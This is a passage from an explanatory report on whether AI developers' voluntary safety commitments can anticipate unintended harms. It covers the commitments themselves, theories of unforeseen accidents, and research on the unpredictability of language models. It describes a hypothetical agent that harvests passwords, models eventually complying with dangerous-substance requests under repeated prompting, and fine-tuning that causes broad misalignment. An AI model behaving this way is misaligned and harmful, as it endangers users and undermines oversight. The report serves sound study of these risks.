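# Can voluntary commitments by AI developers be relied on to anticipate the unintended consequences of new systems?

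## What have AI developers promised, and what would relying on it require?

A voluntary commitment by an artificial intelligence (AI) developer is a public promise about its own conduct that no law required it to make. The largest AI developers have made several since 2023, mostly at the invitation of governments. They have promised to look for dangers in new systems before releasing them and to report on what they find. Many have also promised to hold a system back if they cannot make it safe enough.

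Such promises are supposed to catch unintended consequences, among other things. These are effects that the people who built or released a system did not intend, whether or not they foresaw them. For example, a developer may train an AI system to write software because it wants to help programmers, but the same skill may help someone break into a hospital's computer network.

The alternative to a promise is a binding rule, which is a legal duty with an authority that can enforce it and a penalty for breach. The European Union's AI Act contains many such rules. Self-regulation is the broader practice in which an industry or company sets its own standards and enforces them itself. Most of the promises below depart slightly from self-regulation because government officials convened the companies and announced the texts, but the companies still police their own compliance.

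In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) write that voluntary schemes let companies try different ways of reaching the same goal and follow one practice across countries with different laws. They add that companies face no penalty if they stay out, sign and change nothing, or do part of the work where no outsider can check it. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most initiatives for managing AI risk were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of the practices into legal requirements.

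The promises use a few common terms. A model is the program produced by training on large amounts of data, and a frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is far from one now. Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release, for instance by giving it hacking exercises. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail or do harm. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), by lawyers at the firm WilmerHale, describes it as simulating attacks or misuse to develop defences against them.

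The two kinds of testing overlap, and the UK government's 2023 guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, groups them as a single process. But a red team can explore more freely than a fixed set of test questions allows, because those questions measure an ability that somebody already thought to test. The red team still starts from somebody's idea of what might go wrong.

### The White House commitments

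On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fact sheet for the day, which the policy archive AGORA keeps as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), announced that they would start on the commitments immediately. The full text appeared in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and OpenAI also published it under its own name, in *Moving AI governance forward*. In short form, the companies promised to:

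1. red-team their models, using both their own staff and outsiders, for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns;
2. share information with one another and with governments about risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards;
3. protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which amount to the model itself) against theft by hackers or insiders;
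4. reward outsiders who discover and report weaknesses;
5. develop watermarks or similar marks so that people can recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short, and which uses are appropriate;
7. give priority to research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy;
8. build AI systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

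The red-teaming promise bears most directly on unintended consequences, and it is fairly specific about where to look. Companies undertook to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, to hacking, to what happens when a model uses tools or controls physical equipment, to a model's capacity to copy itself, and to societal harms such as discrimination. They did not claim that this would find everything. The text describes model testing as an open area of scientific inquiry, and the companies promised to reward outside reports because they accepted that AI systems "may continue to have weaknesses and vulnerabilities even after robust red-teaming". Their promise on information sharing also refers to "emergent capabilities", which are abilities that appear in a model without anyone having designed them.

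Where the July commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than any of those already released, which included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. The red-teaming promise therefore covered future systems but not the products already on sale.

Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. For this round, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the model-specific promises to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own current best. A company some way behind the leaders could have released one model after another under the July wording without any of them being covered, but the September wording would cover each new model that was its best yet. The September text also loosened the promises by asking companies to attend to the listed dangers "where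 relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The July version had no such qualification, and somebody at the company has to judge what is relevant.

Apple signed in July 2024, which brought the total to sixteen.

The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The White House called the promises "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". In September, its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described them as an important bridge to government action. Biden's executive order on AI, which was part of that action, was later rescinded, but Wang and colleagues point out that this left the companies' promises in place.

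### The G7 code and the Seoul commitments

In October 2023, the G7 group of large advanced economies published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which came out of talks that Japan had started. The code lists eleven actions as "voluntary guidance" for developers to use while governments work out more lasting rules. Much of it follows the White House list, including the actions on red-teaming, public reporting, security for model weights, and watermarks.

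It expects more of developers after a release. They should test at several points in a system's life and, once it is in use, keep watching for incidents, misuse and "emerging risks". They should look for risks "whether accidental or intentional", and the information they share should cover "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities". The G7's list of dangers includes a single event that sets off a chain reaction affecting an entire city or an entire field of activity.

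Any organisation may endorse the code, but there is no list of signatories. The closest thing to one is a reporting scheme, also voluntary, in which developers describe their own practices. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched it on 7 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names thirteen companies that agreed to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese firms. The OECD published a first round of reports from 19 organisations. By 4 May 2026 the number had reached 25, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline from the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

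The Frontier AI Safety Commitments date from 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul that the United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, names sixteen signatories. Nine of them had already signed the White House text: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Zhipu.ai from China, and Elon Musk's xAI. The UK government later added more organisations to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which it last updated on 7 February 2025.

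The White House commitments mostly concern activities such as testing, reporting and research. At Seoul the companies also took on the question of what to do when a test turns up something bad. According to the full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
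- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, with concrete examples;
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
- follow a process fixed in advance if a model reached one, and "in the extreme" decline to develop or deploy the model at all.

Each company was to publish all this in a document of its own before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

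The signatories kept some discretion. Their approaches "may evolve in the future" if they publish the changes and their reasons. They promised to be open with the public about how they carry out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. When the UK government announced the promise to halt dangerous models, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, welcomed it and added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

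The documents the companies promised at Seoul are their safety frameworks. These published policies describe how a developer tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines the frameworks of twelve developers. The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI), a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

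### Harms nobody predicted and warnings nobody acted on

Suppose a town replaces the old bulbs in its traffic lights with LEDs to save electricity. The old bulbs gave off enough heat to melt snow, but the LEDs stay cool. In the first snowstorm, snow covers the lenses, drivers cannot see the signal, and two cars collide. The collision is an unforeseen harm if nobody in a position to act, whether at the town hall or the manufacturer, had predicted it.

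Suppose a tenant tells the landlord that the banister is loose. The landlord intends to fix it but hasn't done so a month later, when a visitor leans on it and falls. The fall is an unheeded harm, meaning one that somebody predicted but nobody acted to prevent.

Both are unintended consequences and can look much alike in an accident report, but they call for different remedies. More imagination or better testing might have helped the town, whereas the landlord needed a reason to pick up the phone. One kind can also turn into the other. If the town leaves its traffic lights as they are, a collision next winter will be an unheeded harm. Some cases are hard to classify, such as when the only warning was very vague or came from an outsider whom nobody with the power to act ever heard.

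AI developers' promises to search for dangers are meant to address unforeseen harms, while their promises to act on what they find are meant to address harms that are foreseen but ignored.

### Four conditions

To rely on a promise is to plan as though it will do its job, and to leave out other precautions on that account. For a voluntary commitment to protect people from a consequence that nobody intended, four things have to go right:

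1. Somebody sees the harm coming, or notices it early.
2. A promise covers it.
3. The company keeps the promise under pressure.
4. If the company breaks the promise, somebody sees the breach and gets it corrected.

Later sections test these conditions one by one, but a hypothetical case shows how they fit together. A developer is about to release a model that can operate a computer for a user, and the model has developed a tendency to collect any passwords it comes across.

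A developer can meet the condition on noticing by foreseeing a problem, as a red team might if it thought to plant passwords in a test file and watch what happens. The developer can also meet it by learning of the problem early, for example from a user's report in the first week, if the damage so far is small. The rewards for outside reports in the White House text and the monitoring in the G7 code are meant to provide this early notice. How soon the developer must notice depends on the harm. A company can withdraw a faulty feature from its own service within hours, but it cannot recall model weights that others have already copied.

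A promise can fail to cover a harm in several ways. The company may not have signed, or the model may fall outside the scope, as every product already on sale did in July 2023. The promise may not include that kind of harm; the thresholds in the Seoul commitments concern severe risks, and the risk assessments are to consider "foreseeable use and misuse". A promise may also require a company to look for problems but not to fix them. A company that red-teams its model, finds the password habit, reports it in full and releases the model anyway has arguably met the literal terms of the White House promise on red-teaming.

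Some promises are much harder to keep under pressure than others. A company can fund research on bias without much difficulty, even in a bad year. But suppose someone discovers the password habit four days before launch, the fix will take six weeks, and a competitor is releasing its own model that week. A record of keeping easy promises is weak evidence of what the company will do then.

A broken commitment is corrected only if someone notices the breach and the company faces some consequence. Wang and colleagues, who scored the signatories of the White House commitments on their public record, found that the commitments included no mechanism for monitoring how companies carried them out. Apart from promising to publish reports on their models, the companies did not agree to disclose what they did to keep their commitments. When a company discloses nothing, outsiders therefore can't easily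 tell whether it is doing everything it promised or nothing at all. If someone does discover a breach, the pressure to correct it has to come from customers, employees, investors, the press, or a government that responds with legislation.

The last condition matters only when a company breaks a promise. An outside observer who catches every broken promise still cannot help with a harm that nobody noticed or that no promise covered. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if each condition holds 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that the arrangement catches a given harm is 0.8 × 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8), or about 61 per cent. If the company never broke its word, that chance would rise only to 64 per cent. If the chance of noticing the harm in time fell from 80 to 20 per cent, the total would drop to about 15 per cent. The assumption of independence is probably too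 generous, since nobody is likely to have written a promise about a harm that nobody can picture.

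## How far can anyone foresee the effects of a complex technology?

Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that someone will notice a harm in time, but since the 1930s social scientists have studied what that chance depends on. *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, a 1936 paper by the American sociologist Robert Merton, listed the reasons people fail to foresee the results of their actions.

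The most obvious reason people fail to foresee effects is ignorance. Merton pointed out that learning more takes time and effort, so people who have to decide soon usually rely on what they already know. He also listed error, where people have the facts but draw the wrong conclusion, often by assuming that what worked last time will work again.

Other items on the list have more to do with what people want. Someone may want the direct result so badly that they never consider what else might follow, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". People can also do what their basic values tell them is right without regard to the consequences. In an example Merton borrowed from the sociologist Max Weber, devout Protestants worked hard and spent little because they thought it their duty, and the wealth they built up then undermined their austere way of life.

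A public prediction can change the thing it predicts. Merton thought Karl Marx's forecast that workers would grow ever poorer had encouraged them to organise and so slowed the trend.

Ignorance and most error on Merton's list are failures of knowledge, although he allowed that some people get things wrong because they don't want to look. Interest and values are failures of motive. *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) instead treats every item on the list as cognitive, meaning that it limits what people can correctly anticipate. This reading is partly right, since a manager whose bonus depends on a launch date may honestly never picture what happens after the launch. But the bonus is the reason he never pictures it, and a better forecasting method won't help him much if he has no reason to use it. A harm can therefore be unforeseen because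 nobody who could have predicted it wanted to try.

A warning is hard to judge afterwards if it led people to prevent the harm it predicted. If an engineer warns that a bridge will fall and the county reinforces it, the bridge stays up, and people may conclude that the engineer was wrong.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem as one of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a technology easily while it is young, but they don't yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

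Collingridge's main example was the car. As Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, anyone could have changed the design or use of cars fairly easily in 1908, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or other social effects. Now that these effects are plain, cars are hard to change. Collingridge called this entrenchment, because other technologies come to depend on an established one, and changing it means changing them too.

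He thought that trying to predict better was hopeless, and proposed making decisions "corrigible" instead, so that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and then undo the damage at little expense. In practice this favours small units, short building times, low fixed costs and developing several alternatives at once. Genus and Stirling list the technologies that he thought failed this test, including nuclear power, the US space shuttle, prefabricated tower blocks, and large irrigation schemes in developing countries.

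Reversibility costs money, and Croy's main objection is that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some of the foresight that Collingridge said nobody had. Suppose a power company can build one large station for £100 million or ten small ones for £12 million each. If demand turns out to be half the forecast, it can stop after five small ones, having spent £60 million, whereas the large station costs £100 million either way. The small stations have the lower expected cost only if the chance of that shortfall is above one in three. Collingridge denied that anyone could estimate such a chance early in the life of a technology.

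Croy replies that prediction is a matter of degree. An engineer in 1990 could foresee far more about the electric car than anyone in 1908 could about the petrol car. He recommends that developers pursue some reversible options, but does not insist that every option be reversible. His objection is also weaker when reversibility costs little. If the ten small stations cost only £1 million more than the large one, a one-in-fifty chance would justify them, and a rough guess may be enough to judge whether the chance is that high.

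Other critics question the sharp line between early and late stages of a technology's development. Genus and Stirling report the philosopher Asle Kiran's view that developers settle what a technology is for, and what it means to people, while it is taking shape. On this view, people have a long middle period in which they know something about the technology's effects and can still change it.

The US law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* tests the dilemma against some forty years of environmental and safety policy. It concludes that the dilemma is real but often manageable, because a new technology need not cause a new kind of harm. A new engine, for example, still burns fuel, and chemists already know what the exhaust does to lungs. In these cases, regulators usually acted late but caught up. They had more trouble with harms caused by newly discovered mechanisms, with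 effects that depended on how people responded to a technology, and with fields so loosely defined that one name covered very different activities. The article places artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and synthetic biology in this last group.

### Accidents that nobody could have pictured

Even people who know a technology well can fail to foresee its effects. The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have accidents that no designer or operator could have anticipated.

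Two properties make a system vulnerable in this way. Its parts interact in complex ways, so a fault in one can affect another that seems unrelated. They are also tightly coupled, with so little slack that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* gives examples of systems with only one of these properties. A dam is tightly coupled, but when part of it fails, everyone understands what is happening. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because if a lecturer is ill, somebody else can take the class.

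Perrow's leading case of a system with both was the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. *Three Mile Island Accident*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official account, puts the start at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, when the main pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, but a reactor core keeps giving off heat after shutdown and still needs cooling.

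Backup pumps started but moved no water. According to *Book Review*, a university course guide to Perrow's book, workers had closed the valves in front of these pumps during maintenance two days earlier, and a repair tag hung over one of the two lights that could have alerted the operators. Meanwhile, pressure rose in the reactor's own cooling circuit, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent.

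From then on, the operators misunderstood the state of the plant. Coolant escaped through the valve for more than two hours. No instrument measured the water level over the core, so they judged it from the high level in a connected tank, the pressurizer. They had been trained not to let that tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency water that the core needed. Over half the core melted, but very little radiation escaped. The NRC estimates that the two million people living nearby received on average about a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

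The operators could easily have dealt with any one of the four failures (the stopped pumps, the closed valves, the stuck valve and the misleading light), but all four occurred within thirteen seconds. Perrow called such an accident "normal", meaning that it follows from the way the system is built, even if it is very rare. He therefore wanted society to redesign the systems that could kill hundreds of people at once, or else scale them back or give them up.

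Nobody had predicted the full combination of failures at Three Mile Island, but somebody had already described its most dangerous part in writing. *Accidents, Normal* notes that three of the four failures had happened before. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found a closer precedent. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the firm that had supplied both reactors, urged his colleagues to send plants clearer instructions, but the firm had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

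The same entry also says that preventable failures are vastly more common than system accidents, the kind Perrow describes, and attributes them partly to pressure to produce. It classes the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill as avoidable, because designers, managers and workers made large mistakes in each of them.

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, began studying why some dangerous operations almost never go wrong. They looked at air traffic control, a Californian electricity company and US Navy aircraft carriers, and attributed their safety records to constant training, habits of reporting and learning from small mistakes, and a commitment to safety at every rank. On a carrier deck, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop a landing.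 If this work, known as high-reliability theory, is right, people don't need to foresee every combination of faults, as long as they notice trouble while it is small and have the authority to act on it.

The Berkeley group picked organisations that already had excellent records, so its case studies can't show that the same habits would make another organisation safe. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. He found that Perrow's fitted better. Training was often ineffective, and the organisations often failed to learn from accidents because doing so would have hurt their own interests. The blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019) points to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who accepted Perrow's description of these systems but was less pessimistic.

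*Social Control of Technological Risks* agrees with the optimists about results, and counts civil aviation and nuclear power among the well-managed risks. It attributes this to layers of backup and to a fairly small number of sites or standard designs run by competent people, and notes that hardly anybody in these fields disputes the need for strict control. But it warns that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of a rare catastrophe, and that knowledge is weakest just after a major change to the system. Organisations need time with a fairly stable technology to develop the habits that make them reliable.

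### Late lessons from early warnings

The European Environment Agency has collected the most extensive evidence on whether people foresaw harms. Its *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contains fourteen case studies of hazards such as asbestos, overfishing and mad cow disease, and a second volume in 2013 added twenty more. In most of the classic cases, somebody gave a credible warning years or decades before anyone acted on it. In 1898, for example, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not complete its ban on asbestos until 1999.

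Herbert Needleman and David Gee describe one example of this, leaded petrol, in the 2013 volume. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. The following year five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey plant that made the compound, and dozens more fell ill. At a conference that the US Surgeon General called in May 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the harm to the public would build up very gradually, and that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. This was roughly the dilemma that Collingridge described 55 years later.

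The industry's chief medical adviser, Robert Kehoe, replied that critics had to show actual harm before anyone restricted leaded petrol. A government committee studied 252 workers over several months and found no good grounds for a ban. It asked for further publicly funded research, but the industry paid for most of the research over the next forty years. Genus and Stirling describe how Collingridge used Kehoe, whose findings set a limit for safe exposure to lead that turned out to be wrong, to illustrate the danger of letting a few experts dominate a field. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

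Even in this case, the critics foresaw only part of the harm. In 1925 they knew that lead was a poison and expected it to accumulate, but the evidence that small amounts lower children's intelligence came half a century later, partly from Needleman's own research.

Midgley also led the development of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers welcomed around 1930 because the refrigerants they replaced were toxic or caught fire. Nobody warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, because nobody knew they could until the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out the mechanism in 1974. *Social Control of Technological Risks* says that in nearly all the most contentious environmental problems of the past half century, scientists discovered a previously unknown mechanism of harm after the product was in wide use. This account and the European Environment Agency's mostly describe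 different stages of the same harm, before and after someone discovers it, so they conflict less than they seem to.

These cases cannot be used to estimate how often people foresee a technology's harms, because the agency chose them for their lessons and could not include harms that nobody has noticed yet. They do show that in a large share of the best-known disasters, people failed to act as well as to see the harm.

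They leave out the warnings that proved false. If most warnings are false, people who ignore them may be acting sensibly. In the 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of precaution had presented as false alarms, meaning that regulators had acted against a risk that later proved absent or trivial. They accepted only four as false alarms: the US swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and the response to a fungal disease of maize. In most of the others, the risk was real, scientists had not settled the question, or no regulator had acted on the alarm.

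Four in 88 is under five per cent, but this does not mean that 95 per cent of warnings are correct. The 88 cases came from critics' lists of regulatory mistakes, which left out false alarms that no regulator acted on. Some of the unsettled cases may also turn out to be false alarms. The review is good evidence that regulators have overreacted less often than critics claim, but much weaker evidence of how often a new warning should be believed.

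### Preparing for effects without predicting them

The US Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to inform legislators about the likely effects of new technologies, and stopped funding it in 1995. *Social Control of Technological Risks* judges that technology assessment in general has rarely achieved its original aim of guiding decisions about risk in advance. Assessors moved to easier questions, or the work became a formality. The article attributes this to the fact that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while its harms come later and are spread across everybody.

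Later approaches gave up on forecasting. Constructive technology assessment, which Dutch researchers developed in the 1980s, brings developers together with regulators, users and critics while the design can still change in response to objections. The political scientist David Guston has promoted a broader programme called anticipatory governance, which he defines in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) as a capacity, spread across society, to manage new technologies while that is still possible. People build this capacity by working through several plausible futures without assuming any one of them will happen, involving the public early, and placing social scientists in laboratories to ask researchers about their choices as they make them. Similarly, a fire drill helps a school find problems such as sticking doors without predicting where a fire will start.

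People who take this approach accept Collingridge's doubts about prediction and try to make better use of the period when a technology is still easy to change. How well this works is hard to tell, because nobody can count the harms that a workshop prevented. It also helps people who lack imagination or information more than people who have a reason not to listen. Genus and Stirling report criticism that public engagement has remained marginal to the governance of science and innovation, and that the key commitments are made elsewhere, often before the public is invited in.

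## Why is an AI system's behaviour hard to predict before release?

The developers of a large language model (the kind of AI model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) do not choose its abilities the way engineers chose every valve and pump at Three Mile Island. Even those engineers did not foresee how the parts would fail together. Developers train a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. They then train it further to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. The model's abilities depend on its parameters, but nobody can yet work out a complete list of those abilities by inspecting the parameters, so developers mostly find out what the model does by running it.

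### Error falls smoothly, but abilities may jump

Developers can predict very well a larger model's average error in guessing the next word, known as the loss. The loss falls along a regular curve, called a scaling law, as they add parameters, data and computing power. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that this pattern held over several orders of magnitude, and that it made companies more willing to pay for large models because they knew roughly what they would get.

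Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, also gave examples of abilities that appeared suddenly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 per cent of the time. A version with 13 billion was right 8 per cent of the time, and the full model, with 175 billion, was right 80 per cent of the time. They compare this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a particular day. Sums make up a tiny part of all text, so a model can become much better at them while its average error hardly changes. Harmful abilities could appear just as suddenly.

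Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many more examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One example is a test in which a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design might be the reason. Google later beat chance with a model about three times as large, without making the design changes that GPT-3's developers had suggested.

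A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps mostly came from the way researchers marked the tests. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the marker gives credit only if every digit is right. Steady improvement on each digit then produces a sharp rise in the score. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 3 per cent (0.5 to the power of five). At 80 per cent per digit it will score 33 per cent, and at 95 per cent it will score 77 per cent.

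When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong digits in GPT-3's answers instead, the jump became a smooth slope. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Wei and colleagues had already considered whether scoring rules explained the jumps. They thought this explanation incomplete, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, which have no half-finished answers to credit. Schaeffer and colleagues replied by scoring the probability that a model assigned to each option, which removed the jumps in LaMDA, a family of Google models whose outputs they could check.

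Schaeffer and colleagues were probably right about many of these cases, but a model can still become dangerous suddenly, because danger often depends on an all-or-nothing result. If a break-in takes five steps and any mistake gives the intruder away, a model that improves steadily at each step can go from useless to useful within one or two releases. The steady improvement helps predict this only if someone has measured the model's performance on the individual steps.

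Performance on a particular task doesn't always improve smoothly as models grow. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found steady, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the others, performance fell, went up and down, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Results on the same task could also vary between research groups. On a test of common-sense questions, one group's models improved steadily while another's did not, although the groups had used some of the same training data. Lourie and colleagues only reanalysed existing experiments, and they allow that better methods may remove some of the difficulty. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (January 2026) still described reliably predicting performance on particular tasks as a challenge.

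Chance may also make behaviour hard to predict, because training starts from random numbers. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares ten training runs at each of five model sizes, with a different random start for each run. Some abilities appeared suddenly and at unpredictable points in training, when the model learned a particular way of relating one part of a text to another. The paper builds on work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that models of the same size could solve a task reliably or fail at it completely, depending on the random start. Larger models were more likely to succeed.

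If frontier models behave like this, a developer could train the same model twice and get different abilities, and could at best forecast how likely each ability was. But the largest model in the ten-run experiment had only 410 million parameters. GPT-3 has about 400 times as many, and training a frontier model ten times to find out whether it behaves the same way would be too expensive for any developer.

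### A test is a sample

A developer can test a finished model directly, without having to extrapolate from smaller ones. But people will soon give the model far more prompts (typed questions or instructions) than any tester could.

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of prompts. The chance that it handles *n* random prompts without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often rule out any *p* that would make this chance less than 5 per cent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the largest remaining value, *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. A developer who runs 100,000 random prompts and sees no failures can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the model fails on fewer than about 3 prompts in 100,000.

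If a developer tests a model on 100,000 prompts and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that the model fails on no more than about 3 in every 100,000 prompts. If the public then sends the model a billion prompts a day, that limit still allows 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show this. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need about three billion test prompts without a failure.

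Even this calculation holds only if the test prompts are a random sample of what users will send and somebody recognises each failure when they see it. A test set written in English by software engineers is weak evidence of how the model will answer a frightened teenager writing in Tagalog.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Testers can learn more from each prompt by running it many times. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request for a poison recipe thousands of times and then comply. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the fraction of attempts in which the model complies. This probability is tiny for most prompts, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest values. As people send more prompts, the highest elicitation probability among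 them is likely to rise.

Jones and colleagues found that the worst prompt in a batch becomes more likely to elicit an unwanted behaviour as the batch grows, and that this happens at a fairly regular rate. Their method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. If *p* is the probability that the worst prompt elicits the behaviour, −ln *p* should shrink by about the same factor each time the batch grows tenfold.

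As a made-up example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts works about once in 163,000 attempts, so −ln *p* is 12. Suppose the worst of 1,000 works about once in 3,000 attempts, so −ln *p* is 8. If −ln *p* keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, it will be about 5.3 for 10,000 prompts and 3.6 for 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 should work about once in 35 attempts. The developer can predict this serious weakness without having seen a prompt anywhere near that bad. In practice, Jones and colleagues fitted their line to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test.

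Researchers tested the forecasting method on several of Anthropic's models, using machine-written prompts that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the worst result from 90,000 prompts, based on only 900, were within a factor of ten of the actual result 86 per cent of the time. Across all the prompt-set sizes tested, 72 per cent of forecasts were that accurate. The method underestimated the danger in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method.

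With a tenfold margin of error, a forecast of one success in 1,000 attempts could mean one in 100 or one in 10,000. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem is probably coming, but not to establish that a model is safe. The experiments also stopped at deployments a thousand times larger than the test, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase.

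Most importantly, the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* concludes that the method usually overestimates risk, which is the safer mistake. It can underestimate risk when the test set happens to leave out a rare kind of prompt on which the model often fails, which is when a developer most needs the warning.

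Other researchers are trying to find rare failures with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model towards harmful answers, then corrects for the steering when estimating how likely those answers are. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of training a model to produce examples of its own rare misbehaviour. None of the earlier training methods beat simply sampling until enough genuine examples turn up and then training on those. That approach takes longer the rarer the behaviour is. All of these methods require somebody to name the behaviour before the search begins.

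### Training for one thing can change another

Developers often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little more on examples chosen for a particular purpose. Jan Betley and colleagues showed how far the effects can spread in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

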